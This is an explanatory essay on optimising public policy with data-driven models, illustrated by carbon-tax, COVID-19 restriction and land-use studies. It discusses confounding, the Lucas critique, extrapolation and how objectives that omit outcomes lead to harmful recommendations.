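# Choosing objectives and welfare indicators when policy is optimised with data

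## What does it mean to optimise a policy with data?

Optimising a policy with data means using a computer model to search for the policy that scores best on a chosen measure. The model describes how policies lead to results, and its builders base at least part of that description on historical data. The policy may be a carbon tax, a set of restrictions during an epidemic or a plan for how much land to keep as forest. The measure may be gross domestic product (GDP), total emissions or the number of people who fall ill. Economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists all do this kind of work, often under different names, but it has the same few parts in each field.

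*Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek, 2025) illustrates the parts of a policy optimisation problem. It models an economy in which twelve generations are alive at once and production warms the climate. The circumstances are the facts that a government cannot choose, such as how much carbon dioxide is already in the air. The levers are the quantities that the policy sets, here the tax rate and the shares of revenue returned to people of different ages. From these the model predicts outcomes, above all how much each generation will consume over its life. The objective is the number to maximise, here a weighted sum of the expected lifetime well-being of forty successive generations. A constraint is a limit that a policy must satisfy however well it scores on the objective. The paper imposes a strict one, that no generation may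 end up worse off than it would be without the tax. The optimiser is the procedure that searches the possible policies for the best one.

One formula covers the general problem:

$$p^{*} = \underset{p \in \mathcal{P}}{\arg\max}\; J\big(\hat{O}(p)\big)$$

Here $p$ is a policy, meaning a rule for setting the levers in whatever circumstances arise (a fixed tax rate is the simplest case). $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of policies that the constraints allow, and $\hat{O}(p)$ is the outcomes that the model predicts under policy $p$. The objective $J$ turns those outcomes into a number. "Arg max" means the policy for which that number is largest, written $p^{*}$. Where less is better, as with emissions, the analyst puts a minus sign in front of $J$.

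The formula ranks policies by their predicted outcomes, not their real ones, so $p^{*}$ is the best policy within the model. Even a guarantee such as "no generation worse off" applies only to predicted outcomes.

The constraints can matter as much as the objective. Kübler and colleagues first searched for the best tax without protecting each generation. Overall welfare rose by the equivalent of a 1.6% increase in consumption, but the earliest generations lost up to 5%. They then added that protection as a constraint and let the optimiser also choose how to share the revenue. The gain fell to 0.42%, and the recommended tax was much lower. Both runs used the same economy and welfare weights, and differed only in the policy levers and the set of allowed policies.

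### Evolutionary Surrogate-assisted Prescription

Kübler and colleagues could write their economy down in equations. Often no such equations are available, but there are records of past decisions and what followed them. Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), at the technology company Cognizant, introduced a method for this situation, called ESP, in *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription*. ESP uses two models. A predictor takes the circumstances $C$ and the lever settings $A$ and returns the expected outcomes, $(C, A) \mapsto O'$. A prescriptor takes the circumstances alone and returns lever settings, $C \mapsto A$. The prescriptor is a neural network, and it is the policy $p$ in the formula above.

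Training the predictor is ordinary machine learning, because the records pair each past decision with its result. The prescriptor is harder. Records show what decision-makers did, and not what they ought to have done, so there are no right answers for a network to imitate. It has to come out of a search, and the whole method is a loop:

1. Train a predictor on the historical records.
2. Evolve prescriptors, with the predictor standing in for the world when the program scores them.
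3. Put the best prescriptor to work in the real world.
4. Add the results to the records.
5. Start again, until the outcomes are good enough or stop improving.

A predictor used this way is called a surrogate model. It is a fast model, learned from data or from a slower simulation, that the optimiser uses to evaluate policies instead of testing them in the real world.

The best-documented use of ESP on public policy dates from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, took daily case counts and a University of Oxford database of government restrictions. The database graded eight kinds of restriction, such as school closing and limits on gatherings, from zero up to a maximum of two, three or four. Their predictor looked at the previous 21 days and estimated the factor by which cases would grow the next day,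 as a product of two learned parts:

$$\hat{R} = \big(1 - g(\text{restrictions})\big)\, h(\text{recent growth})$$

The part $h$ is the growth the disease would have without restrictions, and $g$, between 0 and 1, is the share of that growth that the restrictions remove. The program could simulate the epidemic for months ahead by feeding each day's prediction back in as the next day's input. The team trained one version on data up to 6 May 2020 and tested it on the following two weeks in the twenty countries with the most cases. Its forecasts of each country's two-week total were off by 42% of the true figure on average, compared with 64% for a simple linear model.

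They then evolved the prescriptors. The program began with 250 small neural networks whose connection weights were random. Each network took the recent case figures as input and set the eight restrictions, and the predictor then estimated the next day's cases. This cycle repeated for 180 simulated days in twenty countries. The program scored each network on the average number of predicted new cases and the average total strictness of the restrictions, with lower scores being better. Strictness was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, which here was economic cost. The program kept the best 6% of networks, bred new ones by mixing the weights of good performers, altered some weights at random and scored the new generation. After 110 generations, or about three days of computing, it had produced networks that struck different compromises between the two scores.

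Such a collection is a Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. The prescriptors ranged from one that imposed every restriction at full strength to one that lifted them all, and people were left to choose among them. One from the middle, applied to Italy in May 2020, kept schools and workplaces closed and relaxed most of the other restrictions.

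Miikkulainen and colleagues had to skip step 3, since no government had made the system part of its decisions. This matters because step 3 corrects the predictor with the true results of the recommended actions. Francon and colleagues first showed the method on toy problems, where this step is easy to carry out. In one of them the right action was a known wavy curve, and ESP settled close to it within 125 trials, while two rival methods were still far off after 1,000. The same correction is available in some engineering work. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), for example, the surrogate keeps learning from new data that the best controllers produce. A surrogate for a national epidemic policy gets new data too, but only about the policies that governments happen to choose.

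### Where a model's content comes from

ESP works with any predictor, and Miikkulainen and colleagues note that a conventional epidemic simulation could have served as the predictor. Different kinds of model vary in how much of their content comes from the data and how much from the authors.

A learned surrogate relies most on data. In the COVID-19 predictor, the size of every effect came from the case records. Even so, the authors chose which eight restrictions to include and how far back to look. They also built in a rule that a stricter measure can never be less effective, which is a sensible assumption but one that the data could not overturn.

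Other surrogates learn from a simulation, so their data depend on its builders' assumptions. *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (Young, Francon and colleagues, 2023) applies ESP to land use, using a surrogate of a carbon-accounting model that was too slow to run during the search. In *Machine Learning Simulates Agent-Based Model Towards Policy*, Furtado and Andreão (2022) started from 11,076 runs of a simulation of Brazilian cities, in which households and firms trade homes, goods and labour according to fixed rules. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to reproduce the results, then used it to evaluate a million further combinations of settings. They regard the larger number as a source of robustness. The extra predictions cover the simulation's possible settings far more thoroughly, but they add no new observations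 of Brazil.

System dynamics models, by contrast, depend less on data. They describe a system as stocks (quantities that accumulate, such as a population), flows (the rates at which stocks change, such as births and deaths) and feedback loops between them. World3, a global model from the 1970s, is an example. In *SDGym*, which describes a Google Research software library for training learning programs on such models, Klu, Sethi and colleagues (2023) observe that the models can work with little data because domain knowledge and qualitative judgement fill the gaps. Modellers decide which loops exist and use any available measurements to help set the starting levels and the strength of each link.

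An integrated assessment model represents the economy and the climate together. DICE is the standard example, and the carbon-tax model of Kübler and colleagues is of the same type. Some parts of their model have firm empirical support, such as the nearly proportional relation between cumulative emissions and warming. Other parts are formulas they chose from earlier economic work. For instance, the damage function includes a term that raises temperature, relative to a tipping point, to the power 6.754, so losses rise very steeply beyond a certain warming. Another equation, whose parameters they also set, describes how much a person's well-being rises with consumption.

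The kinds can also be layered. Kübler and colleagues trained a neural network to solve their model of the economy for a range of tax rules at once, fitted a second, even faster surrogate to the resulting welfare figures, and ran the optimiser on that surrogate. The procedure takes hours on a laptop, while they estimate that older methods take up to tens of thousands of processor-hours. This speed makes the search possible but does not reduce the uncertainty in the damage function.

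### Forecasting, comparing scenarios and searching

The same model can serve three different purposes, which people tend to confuse in public discussion. Forecasting predicts what will happen under a given policy, usually the current one, and doesn't require an objective.

In a scenario comparison, people write down several policies, run each through the model and compare the results. Hopp, Maia and Sharma (2021) propose this use in *How machine learning could help make government spending greener*. They fitted models for six countries that link foreign aid to the loss of tree cover, using about ten years of annual data for each country. They suggest that officials try out provisional budgets on models like these to see the direction and rough size of the effects, but they warn against taking any prediction as fact. Furtado and Andreão also compare scenarios, on a much bigger scale. People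 had already drawn up the three policies in their study (buying homes for poor families, rent vouchers and cash payments), and they used the objective only to sort the results, labelling a run "optimal" if it fell in the top quarter for GDP and the bottom quarter for income inequality.

In a search, the analyst supplies levers, limits and an objective, and the optimiser constructs the policy, so nobody has to list the candidate policies first. This is useful when there are too many options to examine by hand. Lozano, Garibo i Orts and colleagues (2022), in *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, counted 7,776,000 possible combinations of twelve pandemic restrictions for a single day, far more than any committee could examine. Miikkulainen and colleagues likewise argue that experts testing strategies by hand can try only a few, and only those they think of.

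Changing the objective does not change a forecast, and in a scenario comparison it can only reorder policies that somebody already considered worth proposing. But when an optimiser searches for a policy, a new objective can produce one that nobody had proposed. People who draft scenarios also leave out many absurd or intolerable plans without having to say why. An optimiser excludes only what the constraints rule out, and it gives no weight to anything missing from the objective.

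### Who uses these tools

Most of the users are researchers. University economists wrote the 2025 carbon-tax study. *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems* (2025) describes the chlorination work, which began as a competition entry. Furtado and Andreão work closer to government, at Brazil's Institute for Applied Economic Research. Their city simulation is an agent-based model, and they remark that few of the many such models have helped to change real policy.

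The closest thing to official use came from a contest that the XPRIZE foundation ran in 2020 and 2021, in which teams built predictors and prescriptors for COVID-19 restrictions. According to *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (2024), 102 teams from 23 countries took part. The organisers scored the prescriptions with a predictor, because no region could follow several teams' advice at once. The winners, Lozano and colleagues, were meanwhile sharing forecasts with the president of the regional government of Valencia in Spain, and they report that his office used them during the wave of infections in the winter of 2020–21. They say the predictor reached the government, but they list developing the prescriptor within the government as future work and say they had no real outcomes to measure it against.

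Young and colleagues, who developed ESP, make a somewhat stronger claim, that results from the contest informed decision-makers in Valencia and, on the reopening of schools in autumn 2021, in Iceland. ITU's *Pandemic Resilience Use Case* (2021), a slide deck by the same developers for the United Nations telecommunications agency, also lists recommendations for Icelandic schools. Neither source identifies a decision that officials made because of the system.

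None of these works, including those from 2025 and 2026, documents a government adopting a policy because an optimiser recommended it. An unrecorded case may exist, because ministries do not publish everything they consult.

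## Can a model fitted to the past predict what a new policy would do?

A model that forecasts accurately may still be wrong about what a new policy would do. A policy search requires predicting what would happen if somebody set a lever to a given value. Historical data show what happened when people set the lever for their own reasons, and those reasons often affect the outcome too. For example, governments close schools when an epidemic is growing, and doctors send their sickest patients to intensive care. When a third factor influences both the lever and the outcome in this way, the data mix its effect with the effect of the lever, which statisticians call confounding.

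A model fitted to the past can be badly misleading about what a new policy would do. Suppose a government has records for 100 weeks of an epidemic, half of them calm and half in a surge. A lockdown lowers the weekly growth in cases by 20 percentage points in either kind of week, but the government mostly imposes it during surges.

| Kind of week | Weeks without lockdown | Growth in cases | Weeks with lockdown | Growth in cases |
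|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 40 | 0% | 10 | −20% |
| Surge | 10 | 60% | 40 | 40% |
| All weeks | 50 | 12% | 50 | 28% |

A model whose only input was whether there was a lockdown would predict growth of 28% with one and 12% without. Both forecasts would be right on average as long as the government kept deciding on lockdowns in the same way. An optimiser that used this model to minimise cases would never lock down. But average growth would be 10% with a lockdown every week and 30% with none.

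The two questions have different formulas:

$$P(O \mid A = a) = \sum_{s} P(O \mid a, s)\, P(s \mid a)$$

$$P(O \mid do(A = a)) = \sum_{s} P(O \mid a, s)\, P(s)$$

Here $A$ is the lever, $O$ is the outcome and $s$ is the circumstances, either calm or surge. The first line is P(outcome | lever observed), the chance of an outcome given that the lever was observed at $a$. The second is P(outcome | lever set), where $do(A = a)$ means that somebody sets the lever to $a$ whatever the circumstances. The lines differ only in the last factor, which is $P(s \mid a)$ in the first and $P(s)$ in the second. Surges made up four fifths of the lockdown weeks but only half of all weeks.

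The second formula works only if $s$ includes every factor that influenced both the lever and the outcome. Analysts can rarely confirm this from the data, because the data omit any factor that nobody recorded. The records must also contain each lever setting in each kind of circumstance. The usual check is to test a model on past records it has not seen, but this measures how well the model estimates the first quantity, while optimisation requires the second.

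### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical case in which this difference could have killed people. In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died.

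One of the programs produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually put asthmatic patients straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, points out that these patients also tended to seek help sooner.

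The dataset described each patient by 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and X-ray findings. None of them recorded how intensively the hospital then treated the patient. The model therefore estimated the risk of death for an asthmatic who received the care that asthmatics usually received. A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs to know the risk if the patient is sent home.

A hospital that used the model to allocate care would have ranked patients by predicted risk and sent those with the lowest scores home. Of two otherwise identical patients, the one with asthma would have had the lower score and been sent home first, without the treatment that had made asthma patients' scores low.

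Better accuracy would not have exposed the mistake, because the asthma pattern made the predictions more accurate. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided not to use them on patients. Since the rules contained the asthma pattern, the networks almost certainly did too, and nobody could tell what else they contained. The team instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. It had picked up the same pattern, but a person could correct the asthma weight by hand.

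Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but still readable model to the same data. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and they suspect that early and aggressive care was again the cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the same pattern for heart disease. Experts can correct only the errors they notice, and according to the paper, nobody noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule-based program had produced no rules about them.

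In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care and does not plan to change that care.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas identified a problem that would remain even if past data were free of confounding. People base their behaviour partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships that analysts estimated under the old one. Lucas (1976) concluded in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that a model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can compare policies.

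His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. The leading economic models of the time implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas built a small model in which the same data would appear but the bargain would not exist. Each producer sees the price of its own goods but not the general price level. When its price goes up, demand for its goods may have risen, which is a reason to produce more. Or all prices may be rising together, which is not. Producers judge by the inflation they expected, so output rises above normal only when inflation comes as a surprise. In simplified notation:

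$$y = y^{*} + b\,(\pi - \pi^{e})$$

Here $y$ is output, $y^{*}$ is its normal level, $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^{e}$ is expected inflation and $b$ is the strength of the response. Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and people have long expected inflation of 2%. In a year when inflation reaches 4%, output is 1% above normal and unemployment is low. An economist who plots such years will find a stable line and may advise the government to hold inflation at 4%. Once people expect 4%, inflation no longer surprises them and output returns to normal. The estimated slope was correct, but the line also depended on people expecting 2%. The slope can change too, because if policy makes the general price level more erratic, producers attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less.

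Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. An investment tax credit has a modest effect if firms believe it is permanent, because they can claim it at any time. It has a larger effect if they expect it to end, because they hurry to invest while it lasts. In his calculation, a frequent but always temporary credit had about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that was typically absent for five years and available for one, the ratio was about 4.5, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower it somewhat.

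The 1970s seemed to support Lucas. US inflation reached 12% in December 1974 and unemployment reached 9% the following month, a combination that the old Phillips curve did not allow. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) collects the replies of the economists whose models he had attacked. Many accepted his logic but disputed that it explained the decade. Alan Blinder argued that jumps in oil prices and other supply shocks were mostly to blame. He found that a Phillips curve with oil prices added fitted the data again, and he saw no sign that people's responses to past inflation had changed. Stanley Fischer accepted the theory but objected that its practical importance "should have been demonstrated rather than asserted".

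The objection is fair, and it is a problem for policy search because data from before a policy cannot show how far the policy will shift a fitted relation. The size of the shift is an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case. The risk is greatest where outcomes depend on what people expect, as with taxes, subsidies and restrictions. It is small for physical relations. For example, a government announcement does not change the amount of carbon in a hectare of forest, although it may well change how many hectares farmers clear before a ban.

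### What the COVID-19 system learned from

Both problems affected the system that Miikkulainen and colleagues built to choose pandemic restrictions. Its training data came from twenty countries in the first months of 2020, when governments were tightening measures because cases were rising. About two weeks pass between an infection and its detection, so cases usually kept rising for a while after a government acted. The raw records therefore make restrictions look useless or even harmful.

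The design of the predictor deals with part of this. It adjusts for recent case growth, the $s$ in the second formula above, so it compares countries whose epidemics were growing at similar rates. The built-in rule that a stricter measure can never be less effective also stops the predictor from treating a lockdown as a cause of infection. But the rule fixes only the direction of the effect, so if confounding hid a large benefit, the fitted benefit could still be too small.

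Governments and citizens also reacted to things that the case counts did not contain, such as full hospitals and the news from Italy. Where people began to stay at home voluntarily in the week of a lockdown, the predictor would attribute their caution to the lockdown and overstate its effect. Miikkulainen and colleagues list several weaknesses in their data, including differences in testing and the reduction of regional measures to one national grade, but they do not discuss how governments reacted to rising cases. Their reported forecast errors cannot show how much this reaction matters, because governments were still choosing measures in the same way during the two test weeks.

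Countries also tended to adopt several measures within a short time. Suppose schools and workplaces always closed together, and growth then fell by 40%. A model in which school closures account for 35 points of the fall and workplace closures for 5 would fit the records as well as one with the numbers reversed. The split doesn't affect forecasts as long as the two measures continue to move together. But an optimiser would choose each measure separately, and the two models would lead it to opposite policies. In reality the timing differed somewhat between countries, but a few months of data from twenty countries give only a little information about the effect of each measure.

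This affects the study's main finding, that school and workplace closures matter most and should stay in force longest. The study gives a plausible reason for it, that people spend hours together indoors in both places, but the finding still depends on how much of the combined effect the predictor attributed to each of eight overlapping measures. Some of the evolved policies were even less like anything in the records, opening workplaces one week and partly closing them the next. The study describes this as creative, and notes that the program could not adjust masks, ventilation or remote teaching, so it could soften a measure only by switching it on and off.

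They also applied the system to past dates. For the United Kingdom on 16 March 2020, one of the prescriptors would have closed schools immediately, and the predictor estimated far fewer cases even without a more extensive lockdown. That estimate can't be checked, because the country did something else. Italy was already in lockdown on that date, so the predictor's estimate for a lockdown there can be compared with what happened. It was considerably lower than the number of cases Italy went on to have. Miikkulainen and colleagues suggest that Italians may not yet have been following the rules closely, and that the population was older than elsewhere. The first explanation is close to Lucas's point, since the same official measure can have different effects depending on what people believe about the danger.

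The team attached margins of error to its predictions, and on test data its 90% intervals contained the true value 89.9% of the time. However, the team had drawn the test days at random from the same period as the training days, in 17 countries it had picked because the predictor already worked well there. The margins rightly grew much wider for policies that lifted most restrictions, because few countries had yet done so. But they could not reflect an error that runs through the whole record, such as confounding. The team presented the system as a proof of concept and warned that it could not yet show whether a particular country could safely lift a particular measure.

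### Why country data run out so quickly

Using a model for conditions or policies unlike any in its data is extrapolation, which is hard to avoid with national policies. The eight restrictions in the COVID-19 data allow 43,200 combinations of settings. Twenty countries observed from the start of 2020 to 6 May provide at most about 2,500 daily records, and most of these repeat the previous day's settings. Nearly all the combinations the optimiser could choose are therefore absent from the data.

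Most policy datasets are far smaller than this. Hopp and colleagues used five machine-learning methods to model foreign aid and tree cover, with about ten annual observations per country for training and four for testing. For Madagascar, the best model predicted forest loss fairly accurately from 2016 to 2019, but for some other countries it captured little more than the trend. They suggest that the Madagascar model could help determine how much environmental aid the country should receive. Four good forecasts are weak evidence for that. Donors may well send conservation money to places where forests are disappearing fastest, and a model can use that pattern to predict forest loss even if it contains no information about what the money achieves.

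Adding more countries to the data helps less than it seems to. There are only about two hundred, and their records are not independent because they share oil shocks, recessions, pandemics and new technologies. Within each country, income, energy use, schooling and life expectancy have mostly risen together for decades, so each will predict the others whether or not it causes them.

Some policies would also create conditions that no country has experienced. *MEDEAS-World model calibration for the study of the energy transition* (Martelloni, Di Patti and colleagues, 2019) uses a system dynamics model of the world's economy, energy and climate. A program searched for settings that would make the model's emissions follow a path consistent with 2 °C of warming. In one solution, world GDP per head falls by 1.49% a year from 2026 to 2050, a total loss of nearly a third. The researchers let the program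 consider only negative growth for those years and started its search at −1.5%, so the figure depends heavily on their starting guess. The GDP data used elsewhere in the study begin in 1961, and world income per head has grown enormously since then, so nothing in that period shows how investment, birth rates or governments would respond to 25 years of decline.

A model can run outside the range of its data without any warning, because its equations give an answer for every input. Sometimes the problem shows up during fitting. One calibration of World3 could not estimate deaths from pollution because pollution had never reached the harmful level in the data. An analyst can also penalise the optimiser for going outside the range of the data, but this rules out policies that are really new.

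### Pilots, natural experiments and causal structure

The most direct remedy is to assign the policy at random. In a randomised pilot, a lottery decides which towns or households get it. Assignment then doesn't depend on their circumstances, so these are on average the same in both groups, $P(s \mid a)$ equals $P(s)$, and the two formulas agree. If everyone must eventually get the policy, a government can draw lots for the order in which regions start and compare those that have started with those still waiting.

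Pilots also have limits. Caruana and colleagues observe that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to get better data. No doctor, for example, would send asthmatics home to find out how many die. Infections, workers and firms cross the borders between pilot regions, so each region's result depends partly on what its neighbours do. If a policy covers a whole country, nobody there is left to form a comparison group. With a tax credit like Lucas's, firms that know the credit will end with the pilot may hurry to use it, and the pilot will then exaggerate what a permanent credit would do.

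A natural experiment is a case in which something unrelated to the outcome has already set the policy. For example, if regions fix different school holiday dates years in advance, some schools will be closed and others open during the same week of an epidemic for reasons unrelated to infections. The comparison is still imperfect, because families also travel during holidays. Another approach, difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that adopted a measure with the change over the same period in places that did not. This removes fixed differences between the places and any trend they share. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of this kind which found that lockdowns cost the economy less overall than staying open. The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel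 paths without the measure, which is false if places lock down because their cases are already rising faster.

The other main reply is to write the causes into the model. An early example, *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, answered Lucas by keeping two existing models of the US economy but letting people's expectations adjust to each simulated policy, assuming that they forecast rationally. Lawrence Klein, who had built several of the models under attack, objected that economists were making strong assumptions about expectations without checking them. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, he wanted to survey people repeatedly about their expectations and build the answers into the model. Lucas himself concluded that people's responses to a policy are predictable only when it follows an announced rule that they understand.

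Trott and colleagues applied the structural approach to the pandemic. They simulated the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., by combining a model of unemployment with a standard epidemic model, in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. Learning programs chose how strict each state's restrictions should be and how much the federal government should pay in subsidies. In the simulation, national welfare, a weighted mix of deaths and economic output, was 4.7% higher under the learned policies than under the real ones.

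This model's structure prevents it from predicting, for example, more infections than there are people. It also includes a response to policy, because the simulated states accept stricter measures when subsidies offset some of the economic losses. Trott and colleagues built in that response as an assumption, and the model represents citizens only through the rates of infection and unemployment. The crucial estimate of how much infections fall when restrictions tighten still comes from records of what states chose to do in 2020, so it is open to the same confounding as before. Trott and colleagues take the model's agreement with events in early 2021 as a sign that it can forecast the consequences of policy, but states were still reacting to their own outbreaks in those months.

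They also varied the assumed strength of the effects of restrictions on infections and on jobs. The learned policies still outperformed the real ones unless both effects were far from the fitted values. This is evidence that moderate errors in those two numbers would not overturn the result, but it does not measure how large the errors are. A staggered pilot could estimate the effect on infections directly. The epidemic model could then extend the result from a few regions to the whole country, provided that people respond to the national policy as they did to the pilot.

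## Which variables should the model control, predict and protect?

A model can represent cause and effect correctly and still lead to a bad policy if its builders chose the wrong variables. Before the search for a policy begins, somebody has to choose which quantities the policy may change, which results count and what to leave out. *Reinforcement learning applications in water resource management* (2025), a review of 40 papers, gives an example from city drainage. The policy controls the pumps, and its objective is to use as little energy as possible. With only that objective, the best policy would be to leave the pumps off and let the streets flood. Engineers prevent this by also setting limits on the water level.

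Leaving a variable out has the same effect as including it with a weight of zero:

$$J = w_1 O_1 + w_2 O_2 + 0 \cdot O_3$$

Here $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the outcomes included in the objective, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their weights, and $O_3$ is an outcome left out, such as flooding. The optimiser will accept any loss in $O_3$ for even the smallest gain in the other two. A loss is not certain, since a forest planted to store carbon may also shelter birds that the objective leaves out, but the search does nothing to ensure such benefits.

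People make the same omission without computers. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the number of migratory shorebirds, which eat horseshoe crab eggs, fell steeply after fishing crews took more of the crabs from Delaware Bay in the 1990s. The fisheries commission then began to limit the harvest, and researchers have proposed quota models that track one of these birds, the red knot, alongside the crabs.

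Older optimisation methods also quickly become too slow as variables are added. For nearly a decade, a US government project adjusted the water released from a dam on the Tallapoosa River in Alabama. Its staff had to consider several species, water temperature, recreation and the dam's revenue. According to Chapman and colleagues, the project's model reduced all this to three possible states of the river and four release schedules, and people still disagree about how to balance habitat and recreation.

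### The land-use system

Young and colleagues, who built their land-use system with ESP, divide the world's land into cells a quarter of a degree wide, or about 28 km at the equator. For each cell, the data give the shares of eight types of land: primary forest and other primary vegetation, which people have never cleared or logged; secondary forest and other secondary vegetation, which are growing back after logging or farming; cropland; pasture; rangeland (natural land that animals graze); and cities.

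The system can recommend changes to the shares of five of these types. Young and colleagues fixed the shares of the two primary types because nobody can replant primary forest once it is gone. They also fixed the share of cities, whose needs they left to other decision-makers. The system therefore can't recommend felling primary forest or demolishing a town, whatever the objective.

The first objective is to minimise predicted emissions from land-use change, in tonnes of carbon per hectare. A negative figure means that plants and soil take up carbon. The second objective is to minimise the percentage of land that changes use, which is a proxy for cost.

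The land-use records come from LUH2, a reconstruction of past land use. The emissions figures come from BLUE, a bookkeeping model that calculates emissions rather than measuring them. BLUE assigns a carbon content to each type of vegetation. When land changes use, the model calculates how much carbon the plants and soil will gain or lose over the following decades, and enters the whole amount in the year of the change. BLUE applies the same rules whatever a farmer's reasons for clearing a field, which largely avoids the confounding that affected the COVID-19 records.

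Young and colleagues trained their predictor, a neural network, on about 39 million records from 1851 to 2011 and tested it on 2.4 million from 2012 to 2021. Its average error was 0.050 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.074 for a simple linear model. A random forest did slightly better, at 0.045, but its estimates were far too low for large changes in land use. The researchers chose the neural network because the search often proposes such changes.

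These errors measure how far the predictions are from BLUE's estimates, not from the carbon in real fields. Every predictor was trained on BLUE, so their broad agreement with it, which Young and colleagues take as a sign of reliability, could not reveal a fault in BLUE. BLUE is well regarded, as one of four models used for the land-use figures in the Global Carbon Budget, an annual scientific assessment. But its carbon contents reflect the recent past and don't account for fire, drought or further warming, so a new forest would get full credit even if it burned down in twenty years.

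The team compared the evolved policies with two simple rules that turn land into secondary forest up to a set limit in each cell. One takes land evenly from every type, and the other starts with the type that offers the largest carbon gain in the linear model. When the rules changed 19.8% of the land, they gained 12 and 14 tonnes of carbon per hectare on average. An evolved policy gained 18 tonnes while changing 19.7%.

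That policy beat the better rule on both measures in only one of 24,204 test cells, but it did better on average by making a few very large changes where they would store the most carbon. Most of its changes turned cropland into forest. Compared with the better rule, it changed more land in places such as the US Midwest, South and Southeast Asia and the Pampas of South America, and less in dry regions.

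### What the land-use objective omits

Neither objective includes food output, biodiversity, water, farm incomes or the people who live on the land. The cost measure counts every hectare equally, so planting trees on a wheat field adds the same amount as planting them on unused scrub. Cropland holds little carbon, so turning it into forest brings a large carbon gain per hectare, and neither objective counts the lost harvest. As a result, the evolved policy removed more cropland than either simple rule.

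Young and colleagues recognised the danger to food supplies and ran the search again with a third objective, to change as little cropland as possible. Some of the new policies outperformed the better simple rule on all three measures. The one they examined in detail took slightly less cropland and compensated by taking more pasture.

Pasture also produces food, and the paper's introduction describes both crops and pasture as essential for food supply. Yet Cognizant's *Discovering smarter land-use strategies with AI* (2025), the developers' summary for a general audience, describes the same result as a shift towards pasture and other "less essential areas". Herders would probably not consider pasture less essential. The third objective protected crops but not pasture, so the loss moved to pasture.

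Cropland area is also only a rough proxy for food. The data combine all crops into one type, so a hectare of productive rice paddy counts the same as a hectare of poor millet. The search minimises the average change across cells, so a policy can score well while removing nearly all the fields in one district. This is a real possibility because much of the evolved policies' success comes from large changes in a few places.

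Young and colleagues suggest adding water use, nitrate pollution, food production and regional differences in cost later. They do not discuss biodiversity or the people who would have to stop farming. Cognizant concedes that cutting emissions may reduce cropland, biodiversity or economic productivity, and calls the assumptions simplified. Holding primary vegetation fixed protects some wildlife, but the objective does not distinguish species-rich forests from species-poor ones.

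An online demonstration lets users adjust the recommendations by hand. For one cell in the United Kingdom, the recommendation is to change 29% of the land, mainly from crops and pasture to forest and rangeland, for a gain of 26 tonnes of carbon per hectare. After each adjustment, users see the new carbon figure and percentage of land changed, but nothing about effects such as milk production or local jobs. Human review in this form therefore leaves out the same outcomes as the search.

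### When people become levers

A lever should be something that somebody can set. Several climate studies use AYS, a small model of the world that tracks carbon in the air, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes an action in this model that halves the basic rate of economic growth, from 3% to 1.5% a year. Martelloni and colleagues also treated growth as a lever. A government cannot set growth directly. It could raise taxes, ration fuel or shorten the working week, but each would affect jobs and prices differently.

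Growth is the combined result of what millions of people do. If a model can set an outcome like this directly, the optimiser gets it without the measures needed to produce it, and therefore without their costs. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) reduces this problem by subtracting a penalty for actions that change the economy's course. But its authors had to choose the size of the penalty, and a single figure still cannot show who would bear the costs it stands for.

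The mistake is more dangerous with population, migration and mortality. Suppose a region has 10 million people who each cause 5 tonnes of emissions a year, or 50 million tonnes in total. To reach 45 million, the region could cut emissions per person to 4.5 tonnes or its population to 9 million. If the model can adjust both numbers and its objective is total emissions, the two solutions score the same. If the model also includes the cost of insulation and clean power but no penalty for a smaller population, the optimiser will choose fewer people.

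The model gives the same results however the population falls to 9 million. The region's population could fall because couples chose to have fewer children, because a million people left or because a million people died. Having children and moving are decisions for the people concerned, and preventing deaths is among the main purposes of policy. These distinctions can be hard to see in a table of model settings, which lists death rates and tax rates in the same way.

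The levers should instead be government actions, such as funding clinics, opening schools or issuing visas. Births, migration and deaths then become outcomes, which the model predicts from those actions and people's responses to them. A program that controls the health budget could still reduce emissions by cutting care and shortening lives, so the search also needs a constraint that no policy may raise mortality. If a policy has little effect on population over the period studied, the modeller can treat population as a circumstance and use the same forecast for every option.

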